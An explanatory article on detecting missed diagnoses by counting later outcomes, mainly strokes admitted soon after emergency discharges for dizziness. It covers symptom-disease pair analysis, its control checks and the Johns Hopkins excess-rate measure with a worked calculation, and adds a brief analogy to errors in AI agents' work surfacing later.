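# Using later patient outcomes to find missed diagnoses, and later consequences to find errors in AI agents' work

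## Why a missed diagnosis often shows only later

A diagnosis can be wrong without anyone noticing at the time. One way to find such errors is to follow patients after a visit and count the dangerous diseases that turn up soon afterwards. A disease found days after a diagnosis of a harmless condition may already have been present at the visit. Researchers have developed this method most fully for dizziness, which usually has a harmless cause, often in the inner ear, but occasionally comes from a stroke.

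At the end of March 2017, a New Zealand woman went to the same emergency department four times in three days. At the first visit, doctors treated her for an ear infection, neck pain and a migraine and sent her home. She came back with vertigo (a false sense of spinning) and vomiting. According to a case note from New Zealand's Health and Disability Commissioner, two junior ear, nose and throat doctors examined her, diagnosed migraine and an ear infection that had reached the inner ear, and discharged her without a scan. On the morning of 31 March she came a third time. An emergency doctor raised the possibility of a CT scan, but she again went home with her vertigo attributed to her ear. She returned that evening, and a senior doctor ordered the scan. It showed a tear in one of the arteries that feed the back of the brain, and two strokes in the cerebellum, which helps control balance. Some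 of the damage was not recent, which suggests it began before the fourth visit.

### Why the visit looked sound

The Health and Disability Commissioner later found a pattern of poor care in the specialists' two examinations. But the doctors who sent her home had an explanation that fitted what they saw, and a stroke at the back of the brain can look very much like an ear problem. *Diagnostic Errors in the Acutely Dizzy Patient* (Tarnutzer, Koohi and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of patients with sudden, persistent vertigo. Among those whose vertigo came from the brain, 66% had none of the obvious neurological signs, such as a drooping face, slurred speech or weakness down one side. Even the type of MRI best suited to fresh strokes may miss the stroke in up to 20% of cases during the first 24 to 48 hours.

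A diagnosis of a harmless cause is also usually correct. Only about 3–5% of acutely dizzy patients turn out to have had an ischaemic stroke, the kind caused by a blocked artery, so a doctor who never suspected one would be right about stroke nearly every time. Yet Tarnutzer and colleagues cite a population-based estimate that emergency departments miss roughly 35% of the strokes in this part of the brain that present with dizziness.

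Doctors could correct for this if they heard about their mistakes, but often they don't. The New Zealand patient returned to the same hospital, but many patients go elsewhere. Liberman and Newman-Toker (2018), in *Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error (SPADE)*, cite a one-year study of five health systems in which 25% of the emergency patients who made a second visit went to a different system. In a study of missed subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, 37% of the misdiagnosed patients went to another hospital. Other patients get better even though the diagnosis was wrong, and then nobody has a reason to revisit it.

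The medical record is a poor substitute for feedback because the doctor who made the mistake also wrote the record. A doctor who never thinks of stroke may not test the eye movements that would point to one, and so have no result to record. Liberman and Newman-Toker argue that the clinical details needed to recognise an error are missing more often from charts where an error occurred. A reviewer who reads such a chart without knowing what happened next sees a diagnosis that fits the recorded symptom and examination.

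*The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* (Zwaan and Singh, 2015) describes hindsight bias, which leads reviewers who know the outcome to overestimate how likely it looked at the time. Reviewers also often disagree with one another. A later admission for stroke avoids some of these problems because whether it happened does not depend on what the first doctor wrote.

Work by AI agents poses the same problem. When someone accepts the work as finished, they see a plausible product and often the agent's own account of how it was made. A fault in the work may surface only weeks later, as a failure or a correction that nobody traces back to the original task.

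### Error, missed opportunity and harm

People disagree about what counts as a diagnostic error. The most widely used definition in the United States comes from the National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015). Under this definition, a diagnostic error occurs when a patient does not get an accurate and timely explanation of their health problem, either because nobody established one or because nobody told the patient. The cause does not matter, so a doctor can do everything right and still make a diagnostic error in this sense. The committee that wrote the report deliberately did not set a time limit for "timely", since a reasonable delay may be minutes for one disease and months for another.

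An essay on AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes this definition as good for conceptual thinking but too broad to apply easily in real clinics. The essay argues for the narrower idea of a missed opportunity, meaning a case in which the evidence then available allowed a correct or earlier diagnosis, whether or not the patient came to harm.

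Zwaan and Singh give an example of why the difference matters. A patient with a cough and a temperature of 37.9°C is diagnosed with influenza. Two days later the temperature is 38.9°C and a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. The second visit would look the same in three different cases. If the pneumonia developed between the visits, the first doctor was right. If it was already present but gave no sign, the diagnosis was wrong but nobody missed an opportunity. If listening carefully to the chest would have revealed it on the first day, somebody missed an opportunity to diagnose it.

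Sometimes the doctor chooses to wait. Zwaan and Singh describe a 48-year-old woman with abdominal pain whose doctor considered a bowel obstruction, discussed it with her, and tried a constipation remedy first to spare her a CT scan. She returned the next day with an obstruction, caused by a hernia, that needed surgery. Most of the experts who discussed the case would have called it a delayed diagnosis if her symptoms had made a hernia likely. If constipation had been much more likely, waiting could have been good practice.

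A third term, misdiagnosis-related harm, means harm from delayed or absent treatment of a disease the patient had, or from treatment of a disease the patient did not have. The table applies all three terms to dizzy patients and adds what would show up in a later count of stroke admissions.

| What happened | Diagnostic error? | Missed opportunity? | Misdiagnosis-related harm? | Later stroke admission? |
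|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor stroke taken for an ear problem although the signs were there to find; an avoidable major stroke follows | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minor stroke taken for an ear problem although the signs were there to find; the patient recovers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Minor stroke with a normal examination and a normal scan, taken for an ear problem; an avoidable major stroke follows | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
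| Ear problem taken for a stroke although the examination pointed to the ear; the patient bleeds from the stroke drugs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ear problem correctly diagnosed; an unrelated stroke follows by coincidence | No | No | No | Yes |

Errors that do no lasting damage are probably the largest group. Liberman and Newman-Toker reason that fewer than 20% of people with a minor stroke or its transient form have a major stroke within 90 days. If so, there must be at least five missed diagnoses for every major stroke that follows one. Counting later strokes also wouldn't find false alarms, which are common too. In a German study that Tarnutzer and colleagues cite, 23% of the serious diagnoses that emergency doctors gave dizzy patients were later revised to benign ones, compared with 6% of benign diagnoses revised to serious ones.

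### Why the danger is greatest in the first days

The method works for stroke because a small stroke is often a warning of a larger one. In a transient ischaemic attack (TIA), the blood supply to part of the brain fails briefly and the symptoms pass. A minor stroke causes some permanent damage but only mild symptoms. Either can cause little more than dizziness.

The risk of a stroke after a TIA is highest in the first few days. In *A 5-Decade Analysis of Incidence Trends of Ischemic Stroke*, Shahjouei, Sadighi and colleagues pooled 68 studies with 206,455 patients. After a TIA, 2.4% had a stroke within two days, 3.8% within seven, 4.1% within 30 and 4.7% within 90. So about half of the strokes in the first three months came in the first two days, and about four fifths in the first week.

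A large drug trial called POINT shows the same pattern in finer detail, because it enrolled its 4,881 patients within 12 hours of a TIA or minor stroke. Bourand and Brorson (2022), in *Predictors of very early stroke recurrence in the POINT trial population*, counted 181 patients with a new stroke or other major vascular event in the first seven days, nearly all of them strokes. There were only 100 more events in the remaining 83 days, so the average fell from about 26 a day in the first week to little more than one a day afterwards.

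The cause is probably fatty deposits, or plaques, in the artery wall. These can become inflamed or ulcerated, and clots that form on them break off and lodge in the brain. Bulwa, Mendelson and Brorson (2021), in *Acute Secondary Prevention of Ischemic Stroke*, suggest that such a plaque sheds clots for a short time, until the ulcer heals or the inflammation settles. They base this partly on trial data. If every patient had the same constant risk, the share still free of a new stroke would fall along a simple exponential curve. In the trials, that share instead fell steeply and then almost levelled off. The data closely fit a model in which patients start in a vulnerable state and quickly pass into a stable one, with a constant stroke rate in each. The fitted rate is about 100 times higher in the vulnerable state.

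*DNA-sensing inflammasomes cause recurrent atherosclerotic stroke* pooled data on 1,798 stroke patients and also found far more early recurrences after strokes from diseased large arteries than after strokes with other causes. Events are less concentrated in the first week when the clot forms in the heart. In the observational data that Bulwa and colleagues cite for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, about 40% of the events over 90 days fell in the first week, compared with 58% or more in the main drug trials.

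Treatment also does the most good in these first days. In POINT, 111 patients on aspirin alone had an event in the first week, compared with 70 in a group of nearly equal size that also took clopidogrel, another anti-clotting drug. After the first week, the numbers were similar, at 49 and 51. A patient misdiagnosed with an ear infection and sent home is not prescribed either drug for it, and so misses treatment during the week when it helps most.

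### From one patient to a rate

A single stroke after a visit for dizziness is weak evidence of a missed diagnosis because it may be a coincidence. Across thousands of patients, researchers can estimate how many strokes would occur by coincidence and subtract them. The visit whose diagnosis is in question is called the index visit, and the later event taken as evidence about it, such as an admission for stroke, is called the outcome event. Researchers count outcome events over a fixed observation window, often 30 days for dizziness and stroke.

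Some of these patients would have had a stroke in that month anyway. The base rate is the rate of outcome events expected if no diagnosis had been missed, and the excess rate is the observed rate minus the base rate. The choice of window depends on how the disease progresses. Strokes that stem from a missed warning cluster in the first days and weeks, while unrelated strokes occur at a steady rate. A one-year window would therefore include so many unrelated strokes that the excess would be hard to see, and a two-day window would miss many of the related ones. The method works poorly for diseases such as diabetes, which do their damage slowly and evenly and so produce no such cluster.

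Liberman and Newman-Toker's symptom-disease pair analysis, or SPADE, is a statistical method that links a symptom at one visit to a dangerous disease found soon after. Researchers can start with the symptom and look for later diagnoses of the disease, or start with the disease and look for earlier visits with the symptom.

A look-back design starts from patients with the disease and searches for earlier visits where doctors may have missed it. In one such analysis, of about 190,000 people admitted with a stroke, an unexpectedly large number had gone home from an emergency department with a diagnosis of "benign" dizziness in the previous 14 days. This design is good at finding which symptoms doctors tend to misjudge, but it can't estimate a dizzy patient's risk of stroke because it leaves out the many dizzy people who stayed well.

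A look-forward design starts from patients with a symptom and counts later outcome events. Of about 30,000 people discharged with a diagnosis of benign dizziness, more than expected came back with a stroke within 30 days, most of them early on. The denominator is every discharged patient, so a hospital could track the rate from year to year. Liberman and Newman-Toker recommend looking back first, to find a suspicious pairing of symptom and disease, and then forward to measure it, checking along the way that the link is specific to that pair. Most earlier studies of this type found harm in roughly 0.2% to 2% of visits, too seldom for a doctor to notice a pattern from memory.

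A rate also doesn't identify individual patients. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 dizzy patients have a stroke within a month of going home, where 10 would be expected. That is about 40 more strokes than expected, but there is no way to tell from the rate which 40 they are. A hospital that wants to learn from particular cases needs an electronic trigger, which is a rule run on health records to flag suspicious visits for a trained person to read. A rule that flagged any discharge for dizziness followed within days by a stroke would have included the New Zealand case. Someone would still have had to read the chart and judge, already knowing about the stroke, whether the two junior doctors had enough information to suspect one.

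## Testing whether a symptom and a later disease belong together

A stroke soon after a visit for dizziness is evidence of a missed diagnosis only if the two are connected. Health records contain thousands of diagnoses, and some will follow one another by chance, or because frail people go to hospital often, for many reasons. Liberman and Newman-Toker set out steps for finding symptoms and diseases that may be connected, and checks that a genuine pair should pass.

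### From the disease to the symptom and back

Researchers first choose a disease that does more harm when treatment comes late, such as stroke, and look back through the patients' earlier visits to see which diagnoses were more common than expected. Liberman and Newman-Toker regard this as a way to generate hypotheses. To test one, researchers take an over-represented symptom and look forward from it.

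The later diagnosis must be able to explain the symptoms at the index visit, and it must be unlikely if the first diagnosis was right. Appendicitis a week after a visit for dizziness fails the first condition. A repeat stroke in a patient whose doctors recognised the initial stroke fails the second condition.

Many records contain only the discharge diagnosis and not the complaint that brought the patient in, so researchers have to use a label such as "benign vertigo" in place of the symptom. Liberman and Newman-Toker don't see this as a serious problem, because the diagnosis of a harmless condition is itself the suspected error.

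### Comparing visits before a stroke with ordinary visits

Newman-Toker, Moy and colleagues (2014) carried out the look-back step in *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department*, using records from nine US states. They searched the 30 days before each of 187,188 stroke admissions from 2009 for emergency visits that had ended with the patient going home, and found 28,248 such visits in all.

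Judging whether a diagnosis was unusually common among these visits requires knowing how common it is in general. Dizziness accounted for 1.53% of all emergency visits that ended in discharge. At that rate, about 430 of the 28,248 visits would have been for dizziness, but 1,036 were, which is 2.4 times as many. The table gives the same comparison for the other groups of diagnoses.

| Diagnosis at the earlier visit | Visits in the 30 days before a stroke admission | Share of those visits | Share of all emergency visits ending in discharge | Ratio of the two shares |
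|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dizziness | 1,036 | 3.67% | 1.53% | 2.40 |
| Headache, including migraine | 1,450 | 5.13% | 2.65% | 1.94 |
| Back problems | 677 | 2.40% | 3.06% | 0.78 |
| Abdominal pain | 647 | 2.29% | 4.43% | 0.52 |
| Acute cerebrovascular disease, such as stroke | 4,439 | 15.71% | 0.10% | 157 |
| Everything else | 19,999 | 70.80% | 88.23% | 0.80 |

A ratio close to 1 would have meant that dizziness was no more common before a stroke than among emergency visits in general, so there would have been little reason to pursue it. Ratios below 1 are harder to interpret because the shares must add up to 100%, and the many patients who already had a stroke diagnosis lower every other share. Excluding those patients, the ratio for back problems is about 0.93, close to what chance would produce, and the ratio for dizziness rises to about 2.8.

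A high ratio can mislead too. Stroke patients are older than the average emergency patient. If older people go to hospital more often for dizziness, dizziness would be over-represented even if doctors had never missed a stroke.

The timing of the visits helps to rule out age as the explanation. Someone's age hardly changes within a month, so an age difference would spread the extra dizziness visits evenly over the 30 days. An even spread would suggest that the patients were prone to both dizziness and stroke. Newman-Toker and colleagues found instead that the headache and dizziness visits clustered in the last few days before the stroke admission, as expected if the first visit was for a TIA or minor stroke.

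Timing alone isn't enough to link a symptom to a disease, because people who are becoming seriously ill may go to hospital several times in the days before an admission, whatever is wrong with them. The negative controls were back pain and abdominal pain, which are rarely the main symptom of a stroke, so the researchers expected no connection. Visits for either symptom were spread evenly over the month. If they had also clustered, the cluster of dizziness visits would have been weak evidence of a link to stroke in particular.

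A positive control is a symptom and disease that researchers already have good reason to believe are connected. Liberman and Newman-Toker use headache and stroke, since doctors are known to mistake the headache of a bleed in the brain for a harmless one. If headache had not been followed by more strokes than expected, the most likely explanation would have been that the records or codes were too poor to reveal missed strokes. A negative result for any other symptom would then have been weak evidence that the symptom was unrelated to stroke.

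A finer test compares patients by their first symptom. Dizziness should mainly precede strokes from blocked arteries, while headache should precede bleeds as well. Among patients sent home with dizziness, 6% of the later admissions were for bleeds, compared with 27% among those sent home with headache. Similar percentages would have weakened the case that the first symptom and the later stroke had a common cause.

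### Why one estimate is ten times the other

The nine-state study produced two estimates of how many strokes emergency departments had missed, one about ten times the other. The researchers excluded the 4,439 visits at which doctors had diagnosed cerebrovascular disease. They called the remaining 23,809 visits, equal to 12.7% of the stroke admissions, "potential misses." They used "probable misses" only for the 2,243 patients, equal to 1.2% of the admissions, who had gone home with a diagnosis of headache or dizziness.

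The higher figure is correct only if all of those visits were missed strokes, whatever the diagnosis. They include 1,003 visits for bruises and other superficial injuries, 611 for urinary infections and 487 for sprains and strains. A few of the injuries may have come from falls caused by a stroke, but many of these visits must have been coincidences. The total also includes 1,339 visits at which doctors diagnosed a TIA, so they did recognise a problem with the blood supply to the brain. A patient who went to hospital twice also appears twice in the total, because it counts visits.

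The lower figure, 1.2%, is correct only if doctors missed a stroke in every headache and dizziness patient and in nobody else. It leaves out, for example, a stroke in the cerebellum that a doctor mistook for gastroenteritis. Newman-Toker and colleagues found that visits with other diagnoses also clustered shortly before the stroke, and they concluded that some of these were probably real misses. That is plausible, but TIA visits would cluster in the same way, and an infection can itself raise the risk of a stroke for a few weeks. The true rate could also be below 1.2%, because some of the headaches will have been unrelated to the later stroke.

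Neither figure includes patients who recovered without an admission, died at home, or had their stroke more than 30 days later. Applying the two percentages to the roughly 1.3 million strokes and TIAs in the United States each year gives 15,000 to 165,000 missed cases.

*Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* (Lin, Burke and colleagues, 2025) directly estimates how often an emergency visit comes shortly before a stroke by coincidence. It uses insurance records for Americans aged 65 and over. Of 122,289 stroke admissions, 9.7% followed an emergency department discharge in the previous 30 days. The researchers then picked a random date for each of a group of other people with similar health risks, and 4.0% of them had been to an emergency department and gone home in the 30 days before that date. Subtracting this coincidental rate from the 9.7%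 leaves 5.7%.

This approach doesn't require anyone to decide which symptoms could have come from a stroke. But it can't separate a missed stroke from one that doctors recognised before sending the patient home, because it counts earlier visits with any diagnosis. Lin and colleagues also left out visits on the day of the admission or the day before to avoid counting transfers between hospitals, so they may have excluded some of the earliest returns. There is a separate dispute about how many of the later strokes doctors could have caught.

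The choice of headache and dizziness as the symptoms also affects comparisons between groups of patients. In the nine-state study, 3.98% of stroke patients aged 18 to 44 had a probable miss, compared with 0.59% of those aged 75 or over. After adjustment for other factors, men had 25% lower odds of a probable miss than women, and Black, Hispanic and Asian patients had 18% to 30% higher odds than white patients. Doctors may well think of stroke less readily in young women, but harmless headaches and dizziness are also more common in women, as Newman-Toker and colleagues acknowledge, so more of the women's earlier visits could have been coincidences.

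### Following dizzy patients forward

Kim, Fullerton and Johnston carried out the look-forward step for dizziness in *Risk of vascular events in emergency department patients discharged home* (2011). They identified 31,159 adults whom Californian emergency departments sent home with a main diagnosis of dizziness or vertigo in the first half of 2005. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, 78% were diagnosed with dizziness and 22% with vertigo, so many went home with a diagnosis that named their symptom without explaining it.

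The researchers linked these visits to hospital admissions across the state and to national death records, so they could count strokes in patients who later went to a different Californian hospital. The rate was 30.2 strokes per 10,000 patients per month in the first month and 6.5 in the months after that.

This compares the same patients at two times. Their age, sex and smoking history are much the same in the first month as in the fourth, so none of these can explain why the rate fell by more than three quarters. One month at 30.2 strokes per 10,000 patients and five at 6.5 add up to about 63, which matches the 0.63% risk over 180 days that Kim and colleagues reported. They conclude that the risk of stroke in the first month is less than 1 in 500, but the rate they give works out at about 1 in 330.

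Heart attack was the negative control. It shares many causes with stroke, including high blood pressure and smoking, so if the dizzy patients had simply been in poor vascular health, heart attacks should have been more common in the first month too. Liberman and Newman-Toker report that heart attack admissions stayed low and steady. The control isn't perfect, because heart attacks can occasionally cause dizziness, but that would have tended to produce an early rise, so the absence of one makes the result more convincing.

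Liberman and Newman-Toker are less consistent about the positive control. For the look-forward analysis, they suggest using bleeding within the brain because it is also a disease of the brain's blood vessels. But in their list of subgroup checks, they expect dizziness to precede strokes from blocked arteries and not bleeds. Either expectation can be defended, but the controls are only a real test if researchers write down in advance what they expect. Otherwise, they could treat any result as a success.

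Orwig (2011), an emergency medicine trainee, pointed out in an appraisal of the study that it had no separate comparison group. Without one, it is hard to rule out that strokes are more common in the month after any emergency visit. A later Canadian study had one. According to HealthDay's *Low risk of stroke after peripheral vestibular disorder* (2015), the researchers matched patients sent home with an inner-ear diagnosis to similar patients sent home with other complaints. They concluded that the risk of stroke was low but that doctors were mistaking some strokes for inner-ear disorders.

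### Evidence from outside the original records

All of these checks use coded records, so a coding habit could affect several of them at once. Liberman and Newman-Toker therefore also recommend repeating the analysis in other data sets and comparing the results with chart reviews and surveys. A pattern that appeared in only one data set might reflect local coding or chance.

Another check is whether outcome events are more common where the diagnostic process was weaker. For example, dizzy patients who needed an MRI but had a CT scan, which often misses a fresh stroke at the back of the brain, would be expected to have more strokes later. A cruder example comes from the nine-state study. The odds of a probable miss were more than six times as high on days when an emergency department admitted the smallest share of its patients as on days when it admitted the largest share. This fits the idea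 that doctors sent home people who needed further tests. But a visit can count as a miss only if the patient went home, so some of the difference follows from the definition.

The most persuasive check would be an experiment, such as teaching a hospital's doctors a better way to examine dizzy patients and seeing whether the early peak in strokes shrinks. If it did, that would be strong evidence that missed diagnoses contributed to the peak. When Liberman and Newman-Toker published their paper in 2018, nobody had validated the method directly against cases where the true diagnosis at the first visit was known. They doubted that chart review could establish those diagnoses, given its own weaknesses, and suggested using video recordings of visits or data from a randomised trial.

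### Which diseases suit the method

The method works best for a disease that soon gets worse without treatment and begins with a symptom doctors often attribute to something harmless. Dhaliwal and Shojania (2018), in *The data of diagnostic error*, add that the symptom and the disease need a strong statistical link in both directions. Heart attack meets these conditions when paired with chest pain, but not with dizziness.

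Sharp, Baecker and colleagues, in *Missed acute myocardial infarction in the emergency department*, tested the link between chest pain or breathlessness and a later heart attack in a single large US health system. They looked back from 44,473 heart attack admissions and found that these two symptoms were the most over-represented plausible diagnoses among earlier discharges. They estimated that 574 of the admissions, or 1.3%, followed a probable miss. Looking forward, they found 508 heart attack admissions within 30 days of 325,088 discharges for the same symptoms, or about 0.2%. The two counts are close, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because both come from the same records and probably include many of the same patients.

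Researchers have also used the approach to link headache with bleeding around the brain, fainting with blood clots in the lung, and fever with meningitis or sepsis. In each case, a delay of days in diagnosis can leave the patient much sicker.

The disease also has to be common enough to measure a rate. Liberman and Newman-Toker recommend at least 50 to 100 outcome events, which at the usual rates of harm means roughly 5,000 to 50,000 visits. This can be hard to reach for a rare disease such as spinal abscess. Of the ten conditions Lin and colleagues studied, it had the highest rate of earlier emergency discharges, with 17% of admissions following a discharge from an emergency department in the previous nine days. But four years of records from a fifth of the older Americans in traditional Medicare, the public insurance scheme, included only 395 admissions for spinal abscess, 67 of which followed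 such a discharge. A single hospital would see far too few cases.

Chronic diseases such as diabetes and high blood pressure are poor candidates for this method. Cancer and tuberculosis are better candidates, but not ideal, because they get worse over months and their first symptoms, such as tiredness or a cough, have many other causes. Liberman and Newman-Toker suggest looking instead for a change in the pattern of care, such as more visits to a family doctor for new complaints in the six months before a cancer diagnosis.

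Even for a suitable disease, the method can miss a delayed diagnosis if doctors correct it too soon. Dhaliwal and Shojania describe a patient admitted after fainting, whose doctors first blamed low blood volume and found a dangerous heart rhythm only days later. Because this all happened within one hospital stay, there was no second visit to compare with the first.

Researchers differ on how closely a symptom and a disease must match. Dhaliwal and Shojania think the method supports confident conclusions only when one symptom points strongly to one disease. Liberman and Newman-Toker allow researchers to combine several symptoms of one disease, such as chest pain, breathlessness, abdominal pain and fainting for heart attack, or several diseases that share a symptom. Combining them captures more of the unusual cases and increases the sample size. But each added symptom also brings in patients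 who had it and later developed the disease by coincidence, and a strong link between chest pain and heart attack could hide the lack of one for abdominal pain.

The use of symptom-disease pairs to find missed diagnoses is closest to routine for stroke and heart attack. In 2025, the US health research agency AHRQ released a free tool that searches insurance claims for both diseases, and users can adapt it to other pairs. According to Johns Hopkins, whose researchers helped to develop it, the tool counts admissions within seven or 30 days of an emergency visit for a related symptom. It can also start from the admissions and look back for earlier visits. It reports only the observed rates, so hospitals still have to work out how many of those admissions would have happened anyway.

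## Calculating the excess rate of strokes after discharge

Some dizzy patients would have a stroke within a month no matter what their doctors did. Researchers at Johns Hopkins estimate how many by following the same patients later in the year, when the added risk from a missed warning sign should have passed. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Dizzy Stroke ED Specs* describes the calculation in enough detail for a hospital to repeat it.

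The developers submitted the measure in 2021 to the National Quality Forum (NQF), a body that endorsed US healthcare measures, but its review ended before a final decision, according to NQF's *Final Report Spring 2021*. A committee of the Partnership for Quality Measurement later recommended endorsing a newer version, according to *Support outcome measures that reduce misdiagnosis of dizziness and stroke*, an appeal by VeDA, a patient group for people with balance disorders.

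### Which visits count

The measure covers 36 months of emergency visits after which the patient went home with a main diagnosis of "benign dizziness". That label includes named inner-ear conditions, such as benign paroxysmal positional vertigo (brief spells of spinning when the head moves), and codes that name only the symptom.

A patient's first such visit is an index visit. A later one becomes a new index visit only if it comes more than 360 days after the previous index visit, so nobody can have more than four in 36 months. The follow-up for each index visit lasts 360 days, so with a shorter gap the same stroke could count as early after one visit and late after another. This could happen with the 30-day gap that one of NQF's reviewers suggested because the measure is about strokes within 30 days.

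The long gap can cause strokes that follow a missed diagnosis to be counted in the base rate. Suppose a patient goes home with dizziness, comes back with dizziness 100 days later, goes home again and has a stroke ten days after that. The diagnosis was probably missed at the second visit, but that visit isn't an index visit. Because the stroke came 110 days after the first visit, it counts towards the base rate and makes the excess rate slightly lower.

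The measure officially has no exclusions, but the calculation drops visits by patients whose insurance enrolment ended within the next 360 days, because patients who left the insurer would otherwise appear to have had no stroke. Death also ends enrolment, so the rule, applied literally, would remove a patient who died from a stroke that the doctor missed. Anyone using the rule needs to handle deaths separately from other lost follow-up.

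### From two counts to one rate

The first count is the number of index visits followed within 30 days by an admission to any hospital with stroke as the main diagnosis. Each stroke counts against the emergency department that sent the patient home, even if another hospital treated it. Finding these admissions requires data from an insurer or a whole region, since a hospital's own records don't show admissions elsewhere.

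Johns Hopkins Medicine numbers the days from 1 to 30 but doesn't specify whether they include the day of discharge. The risk is highest at the start, so excluding same-day admissions could leave out some missed strokes, but including them would also count some transfers of patients whose stroke the first hospital had already recognised.

The second count is the number of index visits followed by a first stroke admission between day 91 and day 360. This period is 270 days long, so dividing the count by nine gives a 30-day average that can be compared with the first month. Strokes between day 31 and day 90 count towards neither rate. The developers have described the risk after a minor stroke as levelling off by about 30 days in one document and by 90 days in another, and leaving out these two months means the second count starts after the risk has levelled off in either case.

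Let N be the number of index visits, E the number followed by an early stroke, S the number followed by any stroke within 90 days, and L the number followed by a late stroke. The rates per 10,000 visits are then:

Observed rate = 10,000 × (E + 0.001) ÷ (N + 1)

Base rate = 10,000 × (L ÷ 9 + 0.001) ÷ (N − S + 0.997)

Excess rate = observed rate − base rate

The base rate leaves out the S visits because the measure counts only the first stroke after each visit, so a late stroke after an S visit would not count.

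The small constants are included because some statistical formulas, unlike subtraction, don't work with zero counts. They have the same effect as adding one imaginary visit by a patient with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a stroke every 30 days, which the developers chose because it is close to the long-term risk in this group. The 0.997 is that patient's chance of going three months without a stroke. The effect is negligible in a large department, but in a tiny one with a single early stroke among 50 visits, the observed rate falls from 200 to 196 per 10,000. Both rates move towards the same value, so the constants pull the excess slightly towards zero.

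### A worked example

Suppose a group of hospitals has 20,000 index visits. Of these, 40 are followed by a stroke within 30 days and 50 by a stroke within 90 days. Another 90 are followed by a first stroke between day 91 and day 360. The constants change the result by less than 0.001 per 10,000, so they are not in the table.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 40 ÷ 20,000 | 20.0 per 10,000 |
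| Late strokes in an average 30 days | 90 ÷ 9 | 10 |
| Visits with no stroke by day 90 | 20,000 − 50 | 19,950 |
| Base rate | 10 ÷ 19,950 | 5.0 per 10,000 |
| Excess rate | 20.0 − 5.0 | 15.0 per 10,000 |

So the 40 early strokes are about 30 more than the later rate would predict. Removing the 50 visits from the denominator makes little difference here, because the base rate would still round to 5.0 even if 100 were removed.

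Chance alone would make these counts vary from one period to the next. For rare, independent events, the standard error of a count is roughly its square root. For 40 early strokes, that is 6.3 strokes, or 3.2 per 10,000 visits. For 90 late strokes, it is 9.5, which divided by nine is about 1.05, or 0.5 per 10,000. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, which is still about 3.2 per 10,000. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 6.3, so the excess rate is 15 per 10,000, with an approximate confidence interval of 9 to 21.

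Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the early strokes. If the base rate came from a single later month with 10 strokes instead of nine months with 90, the margin would grow only from 6.3 to 6.9. The number of visits matters much more. A department with 2,000 visits, four early strokes and nine late ones would also have an excess of 15, but its interval would run from about −5 to 35. The measure therefore pools three years of visits, but many single hospitals still have too few for a reliable rate.

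Pooling also makes the measure slow to reflect changes. Johns Hopkins recalculates the rate each year over a rolling three-year period, so if a department cut its excess from 15 to 6 per 10,000 at the start of 2025, the average for 2023 to 2025 would still be 12. That result would be complete only near the end of 2026, because the last patients need 360 days of follow-up.

### Whether the later rate is a fair guide

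The subtraction assumes that the later strokes are unrelated to the original misdiagnosis and that, apart from any missed strokes, the patients' risk was the same in the first month as later. Either assumption could be wrong, and the two errors would bias the estimate in opposite directions.

NQF's *Measure Worksheet* on the 2021 review records the methods panel's doubts about the first assumption. A patient whose TIA went unrecognised may still have a narrowed artery or an untreated irregular heartbeat six months later. If that patient then has a stroke, it is counted in the base rate, which makes the base rate too high and the excess too low.

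Treatment after discharge could have the opposite effect. Some dizzy patients see their own doctor, who may find and treat high blood pressure. Others may get the right diagnosis at a clinic and start drugs to prevent a stroke. Their risk then falls below what it was in the first month, so the estimated base rate is too low and the excess too high. The table shows how both possibilities would change the worked example.

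| What is true of the late strokes | Correct base rate per 10,000 | Correct excess rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All are coincidental and treatment made no difference | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| A fifth followed from missed diagnoses | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| Half followed from missed diagnoses | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| Treatment prevented a fifth of the coincidental strokes | 6.3 | 13.7 |
| Treatment prevented half of the coincidental strokes | 10.0 | 10.0 |

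Late strokes from missed diagnoses can't distort the first-month figure very much. Even if all 90 late strokes followed from misses, the excess would be 20 per 10,000, the same as the observed rate. The larger problem is that the measure leaves out the harm from these late strokes. If a fifth of them followed from misses, it would leave out 18 patients, compared with about 32 counted in the first month.

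Treatment has no such ceiling, but a very large effect is unlikely. The developers' submission to NQF cites evidence that prompt prevention lowers the risk of a repeat stroke by up to 80%. That figure applies to people treated quickly after a TIA or minor stroke, who are a small minority of dizzy patients. To halve the later stroke rate for all dizzy patients, treatment would have to reach most of those who were going to have a stroke.

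The location of the strokes gives some evidence that the late ones are mostly coincidental. Dizziness comes mainly from strokes at the back of the brain, so missed strokes should occur there more often than strokes in general do. The developers checked Medicare admissions whose codes recorded which arteries were involved, and 27.8% of all such strokes were at the back of the brain. The share was 53.1% (76 of 143) within 30 days of a dizziness visit but 22.8% (106 of 465) between days 91 and 360, so the late strokes looked much like strokes in general.

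We can do the same subtraction separately for strokes at the back and front of the brain. Early strokes exceeded their later monthly average by about 64 at the back and about 27 at the front. Some excess at the front is expected because those strokes can also cause dizziness. This check is limited because fewer than 1% of the stroke records listed the arteries involved, and doctors may record the location more carefully for some patients than for others.

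Another way to test the assumptions is to plot the strokes week by week. A flat line from day 91 onwards would support them. One NQF reviewer complained that the developers' graphs stopped at 26 weeks, so they showed only about a third of the period used to calculate the base rate.

If the line keeps falling, the right base rate depends on why. Suppose the 90 late strokes were split into 40, 28 and 22 over three successive periods of 90 days. If missed patients were still having strokes in the first of these periods, the last period would give the better base rate, about 3.7 per 10,000, and the excess would be about 16.3. If preventive treatment caused the decline, the first period would give the better base rate, and the excess would be about 13.3. It isn't possible to tell from the curve alone which explanation is right, though prescription records might help.

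### Seven days or thirty

A shorter window includes fewer coincidental strokes. In the pooled studies of TIA patients described earlier, about 93% of the first month's strokes occurred in the first week. If the same were true of the 30 excess strokes in the worked example, the first week would include 28 of them and two or three coincidental strokes. More than nine in ten of the strokes counted would be excess strokes, compared with three in four over 30 days. The excess rate would fall only from 15 to 14 per 10,000.

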